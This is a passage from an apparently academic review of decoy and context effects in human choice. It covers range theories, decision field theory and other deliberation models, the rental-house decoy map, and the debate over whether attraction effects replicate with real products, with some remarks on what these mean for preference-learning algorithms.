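The range term in Parducci's formula implies that a given difference counts for less when the range is wider. Economists have built general theories of choice on this idea and on its opposite. In Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein's model of relative thinking, widening an attribute's range makes people less sensitive to each unit. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's model of focusing, people attend most to the attributes on which the options differ most, so widening the range makes each unit count for more.

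An R decoy for the cheap beer widens the spread in quality, and the two models predict different effects. Under relative thinking, the cheap beer gains, as it did in 1982. Under focusing, buyers focus more on quality, so the expensive beer gains.

Other economic theories lead to the relative-thinking prediction in different ways. Castillo describes a model by Tserenjigmid in which people measure each attribute from the worst value on offer, and differences far from that value matter less. Suppose perceived quality grows with the square root of the distance from the worst beer. Without a decoy, the perceived gap between qualities of 50 and 70 is √20 − 0 ≈ 4.5. The R decoy lowers the worst quality to 40, which reduces the gap to √30 − √10 ≈ 2.3. With R* the gap is 1.9, so this model also implies that R* should do better than R.

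Salience theory, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, is harder to classify. In a 2016 post on relative thinking, the economist Cunningham summarizes it as the claim that people are more sensitive to an attribute when its range is large relative to its average. The R decoy raises this ratio from 0.33 to 0.56 for quality and hardly changes it for price, so it would again favour the expensive beer.

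Cunningham argues that none of these laws holds generally, because each captures an inference that is sensible only in some situations. With two options and two attributes, the choice set implies an exchange rate. If one beer costs 80 cents more than another and is 20 points better, a buyer may conclude that 20 points are worth about 80 cents. If it were 40 points better, the same reasoning would make each point worth less, just as in relative thinking. With more options, the inference and the range law can diverge. One of Cunningham's examples is a choice among three jobs:

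| Salary | Days off |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 199 |
| $105,000 | 189 |
| $110,000 | 189 |

The middle job leaves both ranges unchanged, so a range theory predicts no effect. Cunningham's intuition is that it makes the $110,000 job more attractive, because one can now infer from the list that ten days off are worth between $5,000 and $10,000. The middle job is an F decoy for the $110,000 job, because it ties with that job on days off and adds a third salary between the other two. F decoys had the weakest effect of the placements tested in 1982, so the actual effect may be weaker than Cunningham's intuition implies.

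Daviet and Webb (2019) ran a more direct test in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect* by adding another decoy inside the range that the existing options covered. A theory that weights attributes by range predicts no change in the relative shares of the original options, but the target's relative share fell significantly. This counts against pure range theories, whether they hold that a wider range raises or lowers an attribute's weight. It does not rule out range-frequency theory, because an option inside the range still changes the ranks.

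Their result fits better with a theory in which people compare options in pairs. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, propose one modelled on how sensory neurons encode relative values. In its simplest form, a person divides an option's value on each attribute by the sum of that value and a rival's, then adds up these fractions over all attributes and rivals. For the bikes scored earlier, B (6 for cheapness, 4 for lightness) leads A (3 and 7) by 0.06 when they are the only options. Adding the decoy D (5 and 3) raises the lead to 0.10. The model also produces the compromise effect, without explicitly including the range.

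For a preference learner, the sign of the correction matters more than its exact formula. In the bike example, an attraction effect shifted the estimated utility gap by 0.41. A learner that corrected for it with the wrong sign would have an error of 0.82.

### Castillo's gambles

Castillo tried to separate the effects of range and dominance by extending the range further than Wedell had. The experiment took place at the University of Nottingham in 2016, with 207 participants who each made 28 choices among gambles. At the start, each participant drew a sealed envelope that identified the one choice they would play for real money, using dice on their desk. The riskier gamble in each pair had an expected value about 20% higher than the safer one, whereas most earlier studies used gambles of equal expected value.

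One of Castillo's pairs of gambles was a 65% chance of £8.50 and a 45% chance of £15.50. The table shows the three kinds of decoy that could favour the safer gamble, and the advantage that range-frequency theory predicts for that gamble with each decoy when w = 0.5. Castillo tested each pair with only one kind of decoy, so the table combines designs used with different pairs. The observed effect is how many percentage points more often people chose a gamble when its own decoy was present than when its rival's was. It compares different groups of people and covers all pairs tested with that kind of decoy.

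| Decoy for the safer gamble | Dominated by | Predicted advantage | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of £7.50 | Safer gamble only | 0.31 | +6.8 |
| 50% chance of £1.50 | Safer gamble only | 0.50 | +4.6 |
| 45% chance of £1.50 | Both gambles | 0.38 | −3.8 |

The ordinary decoy produced a small attraction effect. When Castillo compared each person's choices with the two opposing decoys, the effect averaged about 7 points, against 24 in Herne's earlier experiment with gambles. Doubling the range did not strengthen the effect. Making the decoy inferior to both gambles removed or, if anything, reversed it. Range-frequency theory, relative thinking and Tserenjigmid's model all fail here, because in each of them the effect comes from the attribute values and does not depend on dominance.

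Castillo reads the reversal as evidence for the focusing view, in which a wider range makes an attribute count for more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the other theories. The 3.8-point reversal is significant only at the 10% level. Nearly all of it comes from decoys attached to the riskier gamble, which reduced that gamble's share by 4.5 points, while decoys attached to the safer gamble had almost no effect. A regression that allows for differences between participants gives clearer evidence of the drop.

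Averaged across the two orders in which participants saw the decoys, the reversal was 3.9 points, almost the same as in the comparison between different people. Averaging cancels participants' drift toward safer gambles as the session went on, which occurred whatever the decoy. Among those who saw the safer gamble's decoy in the first half and the riskier gamble's in the second, this drift inflated the reversal to a highly significant 9.1 points. Among those who saw the decoys in the opposite order, the effect was 1.3 points in the other direction.

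Participants also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Castillo sorted them by how they responded to each kind of decoy, and counted someone as affected if a decoy moved their choice in at least half of the relevant pairs. Of the 207 participants, 100 chose the same gamble every time or nearly so. Another 68 responded to decoys only when one gamble dominated the decoy and the other did not. Ten responded to dominance in the same way but showed the focusing pattern when both gambles dominated the decoy. Only three behaved as though a wider range made the attribute count for less, with or without dominance. Each classification is based on only a handful of choices, so some must be wrong. Still, a learner that applied the same average correction to everyone would adjust the choices of many people whom the decoys had not affected.

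## The rental-property experiment and the models of deliberation

Most of the theories in the last section were meant to explain only the attraction effect. Since 2001, psychologists have applied a harder test, which requires one model with one set of parameters to produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. A model that passes can predict how a new option will change people's choices, wherever that option lies relative to the others. With a separate model for each effect, a forecaster would have to know beforehand which effect to expect.

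Older models do not produce the similarity, attraction and compromise effects together. Tversky's elimination by aspects produces the similarity effect but not the attraction effect. Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model produces the attraction and compromise effects, but Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001) proved in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* that it cannot produce the similarity effect.

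A few cars show why the test is hard. The scores for A, B, S and D come from Roe and colleagues.

| Car | Economy | Quality | Expected effect of adding it to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | |
| B | 3 | 1 | |
| S | 0.85 | 3.2 | Similarity: A loses more than B |
| D | 0.5 | 2.5 | Attraction: A gains |
| C | 2 | 2 | Compromise: C beats both A and B |

As with the bikes earlier, the effects conflict. S and D are both close to A, so a model that penalizes A for having a close neighbour mispredicts the effect of D, and one that rewards A for it mispredicts the effect of S. C has a neighbour on each side, so a penalty for close neighbours would hurt C most, but the compromise effect requires C to win.

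In all four models below, evidence for each option builds up while the person deliberates, until one option has enough and the person chooses it. The models differ in what counts as evidence and in how the options compete.

### Decision field theory

In Roe and colleagues' model, a buyer considers one attribute at a time and switches between attributes at random. At each step, a car's momentary advantage v is its score on that attribute minus the average score of the other cars, plus some noise. The buyer keeps a running preference P for each car and updates it like this:

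P_i(t+1) = 0.94 × P_i(t) − Σ g_ij × P_j(t) + v_i(t+1), with the sum running over the other cars j.

The 0.94 makes old preferences fade slowly. The number g_ij is how strongly cars i and j inhibit each other, and it is larger for cars that are closer together. Roe and colleagues used 0.025 for neighbours and 0.001 for distant cars. The buyer chooses the car with the highest preference at a deadline, or the first car whose preference reaches a threshold.

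Suppose the choice set is A, B and D. When the buyer thinks about quality, A's advantage is 3 − (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.25, B's is −1.75 and D's is 0.5. When the buyer thinks about economy, A's advantage is −0.75, B's is 2.25 and D's is −1.5. If the buyer splits attention evenly between the two, the averages are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for D. The average preferences start from zero and develop as follows.

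| Step | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.9 | −4.1 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 4.0 | −10.4 |
| Long run | 9.2 | 4.2 | −12.2 |

A and B start level, but D's preference soon becomes strongly negative. Inhibition from an option with a negative preference raises its neighbour's preference. By step 50, D's preference of −10.4 is multiplied by −0.025, which adds 0.26 to the preference for A, its superior neighbour, at each step. This is slightly more than A gains from its own average advantage of 0.25. B is too far from D to benefit. When Roe and colleagues computed choice probabilities for a similar case, A's share rose from 50% without D to 69% with it. With no inhibition between the cars, the attraction effect disappeared.

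The similarity effect arises because the buyer's attention switches between quality and economy. A and S both do well when the buyer thinks about quality and badly when the buyer thinks about economy. They therefore split the choices made when attention favors quality, while B gets those made when attention favors economy. In one example, A beats B by 55% to 45% when they are the only options, but adding an option similar to A leaves B with 40% and A with 30%.

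The similarity effect is strongest without inhibition between neighbouring options and weakens as inhibition increases. The attraction effect needs inhibition, so the model passes the joint test only if inhibition is strong enough to produce the attraction effect but weak enough to preserve the similarity effect. The similarity effect also depends on how much the options differ in ways the experimenter did not plan. When Roe and colleagues increased the noise from these differences tenfold, the similarity effect disappeared but the attraction effect remained.

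The compromise effect has a less obvious cause. C is close to both A and B and inhibits both, so preferences for A and B tend to rise and fall together. A and B therefore split the choices made when both are high, while C does not have to split the choices made when both are low.

The model also explains why the F decoy helped the target less than the R decoy did in the 1982 experiment. F lies closer to the competitor than R does, so some of the boost goes to the competitor.

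Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, review two objections. The first is that preferences below zero have no plausible neural counterpart, although they note that neurons can fall below their firing threshold. The second is that adding a fourth car, worse than D, should undo the attraction effect, because the new car's negative preference would boost D, and a stronger D would then inhibit A. That seems unlikely, but nobody had tested it as of their review.

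### Two other accumulators

Usher and McClelland's leaky competing accumulator, which they applied to these effects in 2004, does not allow negative activity. Each option has an activity level a, which can't fall below zero:

a_i(t+1) = λ × a_i(t) + (1 − λ) × [I_i(t) − β × Σ a_j(t) + noise].

Here λ sets how slowly activity leaks away, and β sets how strongly the options inhibit one another. β is the same for every pair, so an option gets no extra boost from being close to an inferior one. The attraction effect comes from the input I, which is a constant plus the sum of the option's gains and losses against each rival on the attribute under consideration. A gain of size d counts as z = ln(1 + d), and a loss of the same size counts as −(z + z²), so losses count more than equal gains, and large losses disproportionately so.

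When A and B are the only cars, each has an input of −1.2, summed over both attributes and without the constant. When D joins them, A's input rises to −0.4, because A has only gains against D. B's input falls to −1.7, because B now has a second large loss in quality. If C, the middle car, joins instead of D, its input is −1.0 and A and B have −1.7 each, because C's losses are all small. The similarity effect comes from attention switching, as in decision field theory.

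Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote's model of 2014 drops both inhibition and the switching of attention. It extends the linear ballistic accumulator, which Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, designed to be simple enough to solve with formulas. Each option's evidence grows in a straight line at a rate that varies from one choice to the next, and the first to reach a threshold wins. All the context effects are in the average rate:

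rate_i = constant + Σ w(d) × d.

The sum runs over every rival and every attribute, and d is the difference between the two options' subjective values. The weight w(d) = exp(−λ|d|) is larger for smaller differences. With λ = 1, for example, an advantage of 0.5 adds 0.30 to the rate, while an advantage of 2 adds only 0.27. A separate λ for disadvantages can make them count more than advantages.

The causes, as Noguchi and Stewart explain them, are these:

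- **Attraction.** A's small advantages over D get heavy weights.
- **Similarity.** A and S each have a small disadvantage against the other, and those get heavy weights too.
- **Compromise.** The extreme cars have the largest disadvantages. The model also curves the subjective values so that a balanced option such as C is worth more than a lopsided one.

In this model, too, the attraction and similarity effects oppose each other. A small shift in a nearby option's position turns a heavily weighted advantage into a heavily weighted disadvantage. Tsetsos, Chater and Usher objected in 2015 that for every reasonable choice of parameters, some small change in the attribute values reverses the attraction effect.

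### Counting comparisons

Noguchi and Stewart started from recordings of eye movements. People choosing among three options mostly look back and forth between two of them on a single attribute, and most often between the two that are most alike. In multialternative decision by sampling, which extends the decision by sampling theory described earlier, each such comparison gives the winner one unit of evidence, however large the difference. The average rate at which option i gains evidence is

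rate_i = Σ p(evaluate i on attribute k) × p(i wins on k), with the sum running over the attributes k.

A person is more likely to evaluate an option on an attribute when other values on that attribute are close to the option's own. The chance that an advantage registers depends on the percentage difference. A 10% advantage registers half the time, and a 20% advantage almost always does. The person stops comparing when one option is far enough ahead of the average, which takes about two and a half comparisons with Noguchi and Stewart's settings.

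With A, B and D on offer, A can win three of its four comparisons, B two and D one. A and D also get more attention because they are alike, which mostly benefits A. With C instead of D, every car wins two of its four comparisons, but C is evaluated most often because it has close neighbours on both sides. The similarity effect occurs because people overlook small differences. In Noguchi and Stewart's example, one of two near-identical cars beats the other only 13% of the time on the attribute where it is better, and the other only 5%, so much of the attention they attract goes to comparisons that neither wins.

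Unequal attention also improves on the original theory, which implied that the F and R decoys of 1982 should work equally well. R is farther from the competitor than F is, so when R is the decoy, the competitor gets fewer evaluations and the target gets more.

Remembered values enter the comparisons in the same way as displayed ones. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on their receipts fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely the shoppers were to choose the larger prize. This implies that when a preference learner asks many questions in a row, the earlier questions are part of the context. The model also predicts weaker decoy effects among people who know a product well, because they have many remembered values to sample. Earlier studies had found this pattern.

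### A decoy in every position

Most experiments place a decoy at one or two points chosen to produce a particular effect, and several models can fit so few points. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, had already placed decoy gambles at many positions. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, covered the whole attribute space, with rental houses as the options.

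The researchers first measured what each participant thought the houses were worth. The 358 people they recruited online looked at exterior photographs of 250 houses and guessed each one's monthly rent, from $0 to $2,500. Everyone rated every house twice. The researchers invited back the 231 people whose ratings agreed reasonably well with those from a pilot study. For each of them, they dropped the 90 houses with the least consistent ratings and sorted the other 160 into ten quality levels based on that person's own ratings.

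In the second phase, participants saw three houses at a time, each with a rent the researchers had assigned, and ranked them from best to worst value. Stars under each photograph showed their own earlier ratings. Participants earned a bonus for rankings that matched those ratings.

In every choice, house A came from the third-lowest group for both quality and rent, and house B from the third-highest group for both, so by the participant's own ratings they were equally good value. The third house could come from any of the 100 combinations of ten quality levels and ten rent levels. A session had 530 choices, and most participants did two sessions. Excluding people whose choices looked random left 189 participants and over 100,000 rankings.

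People ranked all three houses, so the researchers could see whether A ranked above B even when the third house was the best. Earlier studies had mostly used decoys that few people would choose.

### The map of decoy influence

Decoys moved the split between A and B by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The attraction and compromise effects were clear, but there was no similarity effect on average. This may be because participants judged the houses from photographs, which differ in many unplanned ways. Decision field theory predicts that such differences weaken the similarity effect more than the attraction effect, but Dumbalska and colleagues did not test this explanation.

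The map also showed the reverse of the attraction effect. A third house slightly worse than A moved people toward A, while one slightly better than A moved them toward B. The same pattern held around B, with the roles of A and B swapped. Dumbalska and colleagues call the effect of a better third house "repulsion", but other researchers use that name when an inferior decoy lowers the target's share.

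People who showed a strong attraction effect also tended to show a strong compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect (−0.46). When the researchers broke the individual maps down into independent patterns, one pattern accounted for about 95% of the variance. They concluded that the three effects have a single cause. The correlations support this conclusion better than the 95% figure does, because the researchers describe applying the breakdown to the raw shares, so part of that figure may reflect people's general preference for one house, which is unrelated to decoys.

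Only 22% of participants showed all three effects in the usual direction, and an earlier study had found 23%. The joint test therefore requires a model to reproduce a combination that most individuals don't show. A model for individuals must also fit the participants who don't show it, by allowing parameters to differ between people.

Participants preferred the better, more expensive house B about 70% of the time, although their own ratings made the two houses equal. This was the largest departure from their ratings, and was unrelated to the third house. The researchers suggest that rating the houses first had drawn attention to quality. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 70:30 split is a utility gap of 0.85, while a shift of 3 to 5 percentage points around that split changes the gap by only about 0.14 to 0.24. A preference learner that corrected for the decoys but relied on the ratings would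 have left the larger discrepancy uncorrected.

### Values pushed away from the average

Dumbalska and colleagues reproduced the map with a model that has no deliberation in it. It scores each option on each attribute with an S-shaped curve centred on the average of the three options:

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − m − c) / s)).

Here v is the option's value on the attribute, m is the average value on offer, s sets how steep the curve is, and c allows the curve's centre to lie above or below the average. The model, which the researchers call the adaptive gain model, takes a weighted sum of an option's two scores and converts the totals into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. It has five parameters: s, a c for each attribute, the attribute weight, and a constant that sets how closely choices follow the totals.

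We can try it on the cars, with s = 0.5, both c's at zero and equal weights. With only A and B on offer, each car's two scores add up to 1.00. Adding D, which is worse than A, lowers the average economy from 2 to 1.5 and raises the average quality slightly, from 2 to 2.17, which changes where each car sits on the curve:

| Third car | Economy | Quality | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
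| None | | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D, worse than A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| A car better than A | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Most of the change comes from the fall in average economy. A's economy is now 0.5 below average instead of 1, which raises its economy score from 0.12 to 0.27, while its quality score falls only from 0.88 to 0.84. B gains less from the lower average because its economy score was already near the top of the curve. The third car that is better than A reverses the result, mainly because it raises the average quality from 2 to 2.5. A's quality score then falls from 0.88 to 0.73, while its economy score rises only from 0.12 to 0.16.

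In this model, the compromise and similarity effects are by-products. They appear when the push is stronger for worse decoys than for better ones, or the reverse, so that it extends to the positions where researchers usually test those effects. The model therefore predicts a stronger compromise effect in people who are influenced more by inferior decoys than by superior ones. The data supported this prediction, with a correlation of 0.57.

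### The link to divisive normalization

The adaptive gain formula belongs to a family of models from neuroscience. *Mechanisms of Context Effects in Multi-alternative Decisions* (Tohidi-Moghaddam, 2025) reviews recordings from monkeys in which a neuron's response to a target of fixed value fell as the total value of the other targets rose. Divisive normalization describes this by dividing each value by a measure of the values around it. The simplest version is u = v / (m + c). The recurrent version adds the option's own value to the denominator: u = v / (v + m + c). Replacing v with exp(v/s) and m + c with exp((m + c)/s) in the recurrent version gives the adaptive gain formula exactly.

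The exponentials give the recurrent curve its S shape. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, a thesis chapter based on the same experiment, shows that without them the curve is steepest at low values and then flattens out. This version predicts stronger effects from superior decoys than from inferior ones, whereas the adaptive gain curve predicts equally strong effects from both unless c shifts its centre.

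Simple normalization also predicts that when options have only one attribute, people should confuse the best two more often if the third is more valuable. Suppose three options are worth 10, 8 and 1. Dividing each value by the average of the three leaves a gap of 0.32 between the best two. If the third is worth 7 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.24. Tohidi-Moghaddam cites experiments that found this effect, others that found the opposite and others that found no effect. The dissertation's own perceptual experiments found no effect on choices, but people took longer to decide when the third option had a high value. A formula without a time course cannot represent these slower decisions, so they favour models of deliberation even where choices show no context effect. In a perceptual task with several attributes, the classic decoy effects appeared.

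### Models that fit equally well

Noguchi and Stewart compared three of the deliberation models. They asked 503 people to choose among products such as mouthwash, light bulbs and strawberries, and excluded 150 who had picked a plainly inferior option in a control question. As a group, the remaining 353 showed all three effects. Decision field theory predicted the attraction effect well but underestimated the other two. The ballistic accumulator and decision by sampling predicted the compromise effect well but underestimated the attraction effect. The three models were indistinguishable in expected accuracy on new choices.

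The experiment did not even yield precise estimates of the parameters within a model. The ballistic accumulator's parameter for the curvature of subjective values had an estimate of 41, with a 95% interval from −8 to 72. Apart from the control questions, each person made only three choices among three options.

Noguchi and Stewart then looked beyond the three effects and listed 28 findings from the literature. By their count, their own model, decision by sampling, accounts for 26, decision field theory for 15 and the ballistic accumulator for 14, some only with extra assumptions or changed parameters. Several of the findings come from experiments designed to test decision by sampling. One of the two it misses is the asymmetry that Simonson and Tversky found with cassette players, where a middle option hurt the cheap extreme much more than the expensive one.

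In the rental data, the adaptive gain model clearly beat simple normalization, range normalization, and recurrent normalization without the S shape. It did no better than a version of recurrent normalization that raises values to a power, which also produces an S shape. That version tied with Landry and Webb's pairwise normalization. So even testing 100 decoy positions could not establish whether people compare each option with an average or with its rivals one at a time.

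Dumbalska and colleagues did not include the four deliberation models in this comparison. They had asked for rankings, which do not give usable decision times, so they left dynamic models to future work. Decision times would help distinguish the models, but some overlap would remain. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012) point out that the leaky competing accumulator can approximate several other models of choice when its parameters take certain values.

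Someone choosing among these models can at least consider practical differences. The leaky competing accumulator usually needs a thousand or more simulated decisions to estimate one choice probability, which is slow inside a learning algorithm. The other three deliberation models and the normalization models have formulas for it. Decision by sampling can use attributes in their original units, such as price in dollars and battery life in hours, while decision field theory and the ballistic accumulator need both attributes on a common scale. Deliberation models can also use decision times, but if the data contain only choices, the adaptive gain model is simpler and has done well on the most detailed map of context effects.

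Preference learning, however, also requires a model to recover the right utilities. In the earlier bike example, a decoy led a Bradley–Terry learner to infer a utility gap of 0.41 where there was none. A model that captures only half of the attraction effect would still infer a gap of about 0.2, and changes in its fitted attribute weights could mask the shortfall. Neither Noguchi and Stewart nor Dumbalska and colleagues tested whether models that predict choices equally well also recover the same utilities. A learner's designer can check this by fitting two of the tied models to the same data and comparing how they rank the options. If the rankings differ, choices with the decoy moved or removed can help determine which is right, whereas more choices from the same choice sets may not.

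## Looking for decoy effects with real products and in shops

The experiments behind most models of context effects describe each option by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Shoppers rarely see products that way. Someone buying a television can read the price but judges the picture by looking at it. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin tested whether the attraction effect still occurs when products are not described only by numbers, and concluded that it mostly does not. Their article began a dispute in the *Journal of Marketing Research* that later experiments have narrowed but not settled.

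### Nineteen tests with food, films and views

In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a fruit-flavoured drink, and chose between them. Another group could also choose grape Kool-Aid mixed at half strength, which should have made the full-strength grape more appealing. Instead, the share of people choosing full-strength grape fell from 53% to 39%.

The other 18 studies used the same design. Researchers randomly assigned people to choose between two options or among the same two plus a decoy. The decoys included an apartment seen through a dirty window, a bruised apple, a jelly bean that tasted of grass, and the film *Speed 2*. Samples ranged from 68 to 681 people.

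The target's share rose in three of the 19 studies, stayed the same in two and fell in 14. Frederick and colleagues call such a fall a repulsion effect. Only one of the falls was significant under their strict test, which counted everyone who chose the decoy as having chosen the target.

Most of these studies were too small to rule out a modest attraction effect on their own. With 130 people in each group, for example, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points. Across the studies together, however, the target's share fell by 6 points on average, with a standard error of less than 2, so a typical gain like the 7 points found in 1982 is very unlikely for products of this kind.

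The decoys received about 6% of choices, and the competitors' average share hardly changed. On average, then, the decoys took their buyers from the targets, as the similarity effect predicts, whereas under IIA about half of those buyers would have come from the competitors. The fall in the targets' average share therefore does not mean that the decoys made the targets less appealing.

The only significant fall was for Volvic Spring Water, from 70% to 52%, when the third bottle was "Duck Fart Spring Water", which only 2% chose. Here the decoy does seem to have put people off the target. Frederick and colleagues suggest that a bad product can taint others of its type, much as a mediocre French meal might make someone less keen on an excellent one.

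### The same choices with and without numbers

These products differ from the usual laboratory options in many ways besides lacking numbers, so Frederick and colleagues also kept the options the same and changed only how they displayed one attribute. For gambles, they showed the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they showed picture quality either as a rating or by the sharpness of an image.

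| Target | Competitor | Display | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | 73% chance of $197 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | 73% chance of $12 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | $503 television | Number | 33% | 57% |
| | | Image | 53% | 35% |

All three decoys worked when the attribute was a number, but none did when people had to judge it by eye from a wheel. People could read the wheels well enough. In a follow-up study, their average estimates of the 73% and 28% chances were 71% and 28%. People could also see that the decoy was worse than the target, since only one of the 324 who saw a decoy on a wheel chose it.

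The two gamble displays gave nearly the same shares when the decoy was present (28% and 26% for the larger prizes, 37% and 35% for the smaller ones). Without a decoy, replacing numbers with wheels raised the target's share by 10 to 13 points, almost as much as adding a decoy to the numbers did. A preference learner that removed the decoy's influence would still infer different utilities from the two displays.

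The image result is less certain. The fall from 53% to 35% was marginally significant, and Frederick and colleagues did not find it again when they repeated the study with 4,033 people browsing the web. Of those who saw the decoy, 13% to 16% chose it, which suggests that many people clicked at random. After a correction that discards 40% to 50% of the answers, the decoy raised the target's share from 10% to 23% with ratings and left it almost unchanged with images.

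Numbers might matter because they let people compare how much of one attribute they must give up to get more of another, as Simonson and Tversky suggested for the gasoline question. A decoy that costs much more for slightly better quality can make the target look like a bargain, but people can't make this calculation when the quality is a taste, such as that of grape Kool-Aid.

That is probably not the whole explanation, because asking people to put their own numbers on what they saw brought the effect back only once. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% when people rated the television images before choosing, but it did not help the target when they first estimated the chances on the wheels.

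The attraction effect can also occur without numbers. Trendl (2019), in *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics*, describes experiments by Farmer and colleagues that found it with gambles drawn as rectangles or as grids of coloured squares. In both formats people could still look at the chance and the prize separately. Trendl suspected that the effect depends on this separation, and tested the idea with colours that varied in brightness and intensity, which people tend to see as a whole. The results were inconclusive.

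### What counts as a fair test

Frederick and colleagues also repeated all five earlier studies they knew of that had found the effect with less stylized options. Two of these came from the 1992 paper by Simonson and Tversky that reported the Cross pen result. None of the five replicated. The best-known demonstration also failed to replicate. In the original, a decoy raised the share of Dan Ariely's business students who chose one subscription offer from 32% to 84%.

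In the same issue, Yang and Lynn's (2014) *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. Eleven attempts succeeded, which is more than chance would produce but significantly fewer than studies of that size should have found if the effect were as dependable as its reputation suggests. Pictures and verbal descriptions substantially weakened the effect.

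Huber, Payne and Puto, who had discovered the effect, replied that a decoy should not be expected to work if people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, cannot easily see that the decoy is dominated, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or find the decoy either attractive or repellent. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* (2014), similarly argued that other influences on choice are usually more important, so it is not surprising when they mask the effect. He maintained that well-designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the attributes, and criticized some of the replications as inexact.

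Several of the 19 studies clearly break these conditions. Most people know whether they prefer apples to oranges, and a jelly bean that tastes of earwax repels people. In the hotel study, 13% of people chose the supposedly inferior room, which means many of them did not see it as dominated. But the conditions do not explain the results for the gambles. The same decoy worked when the gambles were described with numbers and failed when they were shown as wheels, although people recognized it as inferior in both cases. Including a price was not enough to produce the effect either, because the decoy failed for the televisions with images, which also had prices.

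Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, tried to meet the conditions with films. Participants first rated a few hundred well-known films from 1 to 7. The researchers then built a separate set of choices for each person. The target and competitor had the same rating from that person, and the decoy was a film similar to the target that the person had rated at least three points lower. Each pair of films appeared once with a decoy for one of them and once with a decoy for the other.

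In the first experiment, 101 people chose the target over the competitor 50% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49% to 52%, but the available ratings suggested that they did not find the decoys very similar to the targets. For the second experiment, the researchers selected films using other people's similarity ratings. Most of the 135 participants, asked after choosing, found the target and decoy similar. They picked the decoy only 4% of the time and chose the target in 50% of the remaining cases, with an interval from 49% to 51%, so greater similarity to the decoy did not help the target.

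This is a precise null result, but it doesn't establish why the decoys had no effect. Because the target and competitor had equal ratings, each decoy film was rated at least three points below both. The decoy resembled the target more, but people had just as much reason to choose the competitor over it. Castillo's and Wedell's experiments with gambles had already shown that a decoy dominated by both options does not produce an attraction effect.

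Rath and colleagues (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, make this the basis of their explanation. They argue that a decoy must lose clearly to the target and yet be hard to compare with the competitor. An attribute table can suggest that a decoy meets this requirement when, for the people choosing, it does not. Consider a common laboratory task in which people pick the largest of three rectangles:

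| Rectangle | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Competitor | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Decoy | 10 | 4 | 40 |

Only the target dominates the decoy on both width and height, because the decoy is wider than the competitor. But someone who sees area directly will notice that the target and the competitor are both larger than the decoy. If people compare the rectangles in pairs by area and count wins, the target and the competitor each beat the decoy once, so neither gains an advantage.

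Rath and colleagues looked for shapes that would avoid this problem. They drew stars by cutting triangles out of the sides of a rectangle, and asked which star would need the least sand to fill it out into a square. They first showed the shapes in pairs to 67 students. People were more accurate when comparing the decoy with the target than with the competitor. The difference was 18 points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles, so stars came closer to the required pattern.

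In the next experiment, 42 students saw three stars at a time. When they chose one of the two better stars, they chose the target 53.7% of the time, a small but clear attraction effect. The stars were shown without numbers and in a triangular layout, where earlier studies with other shapes had found no effect or a reversal.

The explanation fits the stars, the rectangles and the films, but fits the wheels less well. A 28% chance of $30 is plainly worse than a 28% chance of $33 and hard to compare with a 73% chance of $12, whether the chances appear as numbers or as shaded areas. In *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) separate visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that have no natural scale, such as colour. This distinction may help to sort the 19 products, many of which differed in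 flavour or style, but it does not resolve the problem with the wheels, because the shaded part of a wheel is an amount.

### Layout, vague attributes and time pressure

The way a question appears on the screen can reverse a context effect, even when the options stay the same. Spektor and colleagues group the findings under three headings: how the information is arranged, how concrete the attributes are, and how long people deliberate.

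The layout of an ordinary table of numbers can change which context effects people show, even when the information is the same. When each option has its own row, people show the attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When each option has its own column, they show the usual similarity effect, a weak attraction effect or none, and a reversed compromise effect. A 2018 study by Spektor and others, which used rectangles, found the attraction effect when the shapes were in a row but a repulsion effect when they formed a triangle.

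Vague attributes weaken the attraction and compromise effects more than the similarity effect. In experiments where people learn about gambles by watching a series of outcomes instead of reading the odds, the similarity effect is the same as with written odds, but the compromise effect reverses and the attraction effect shrinks, vanishes or reverses.

The attraction and compromise effects grow when people have longer to decide. In one task with gambles drawn as coloured rectangles, a limit of 1.5 seconds almost eliminated the attraction effect. The similarity effect appears even when people have only a quarter of a second. When people set their own pace, the attraction effect is reversed in their fastest choices and takes its usual form in slower ones. The similarity effect shows the opposite pattern, with the usual effect in fast choices and a reversed one in slow choices. An average over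 all response times can therefore combine opposite effects.

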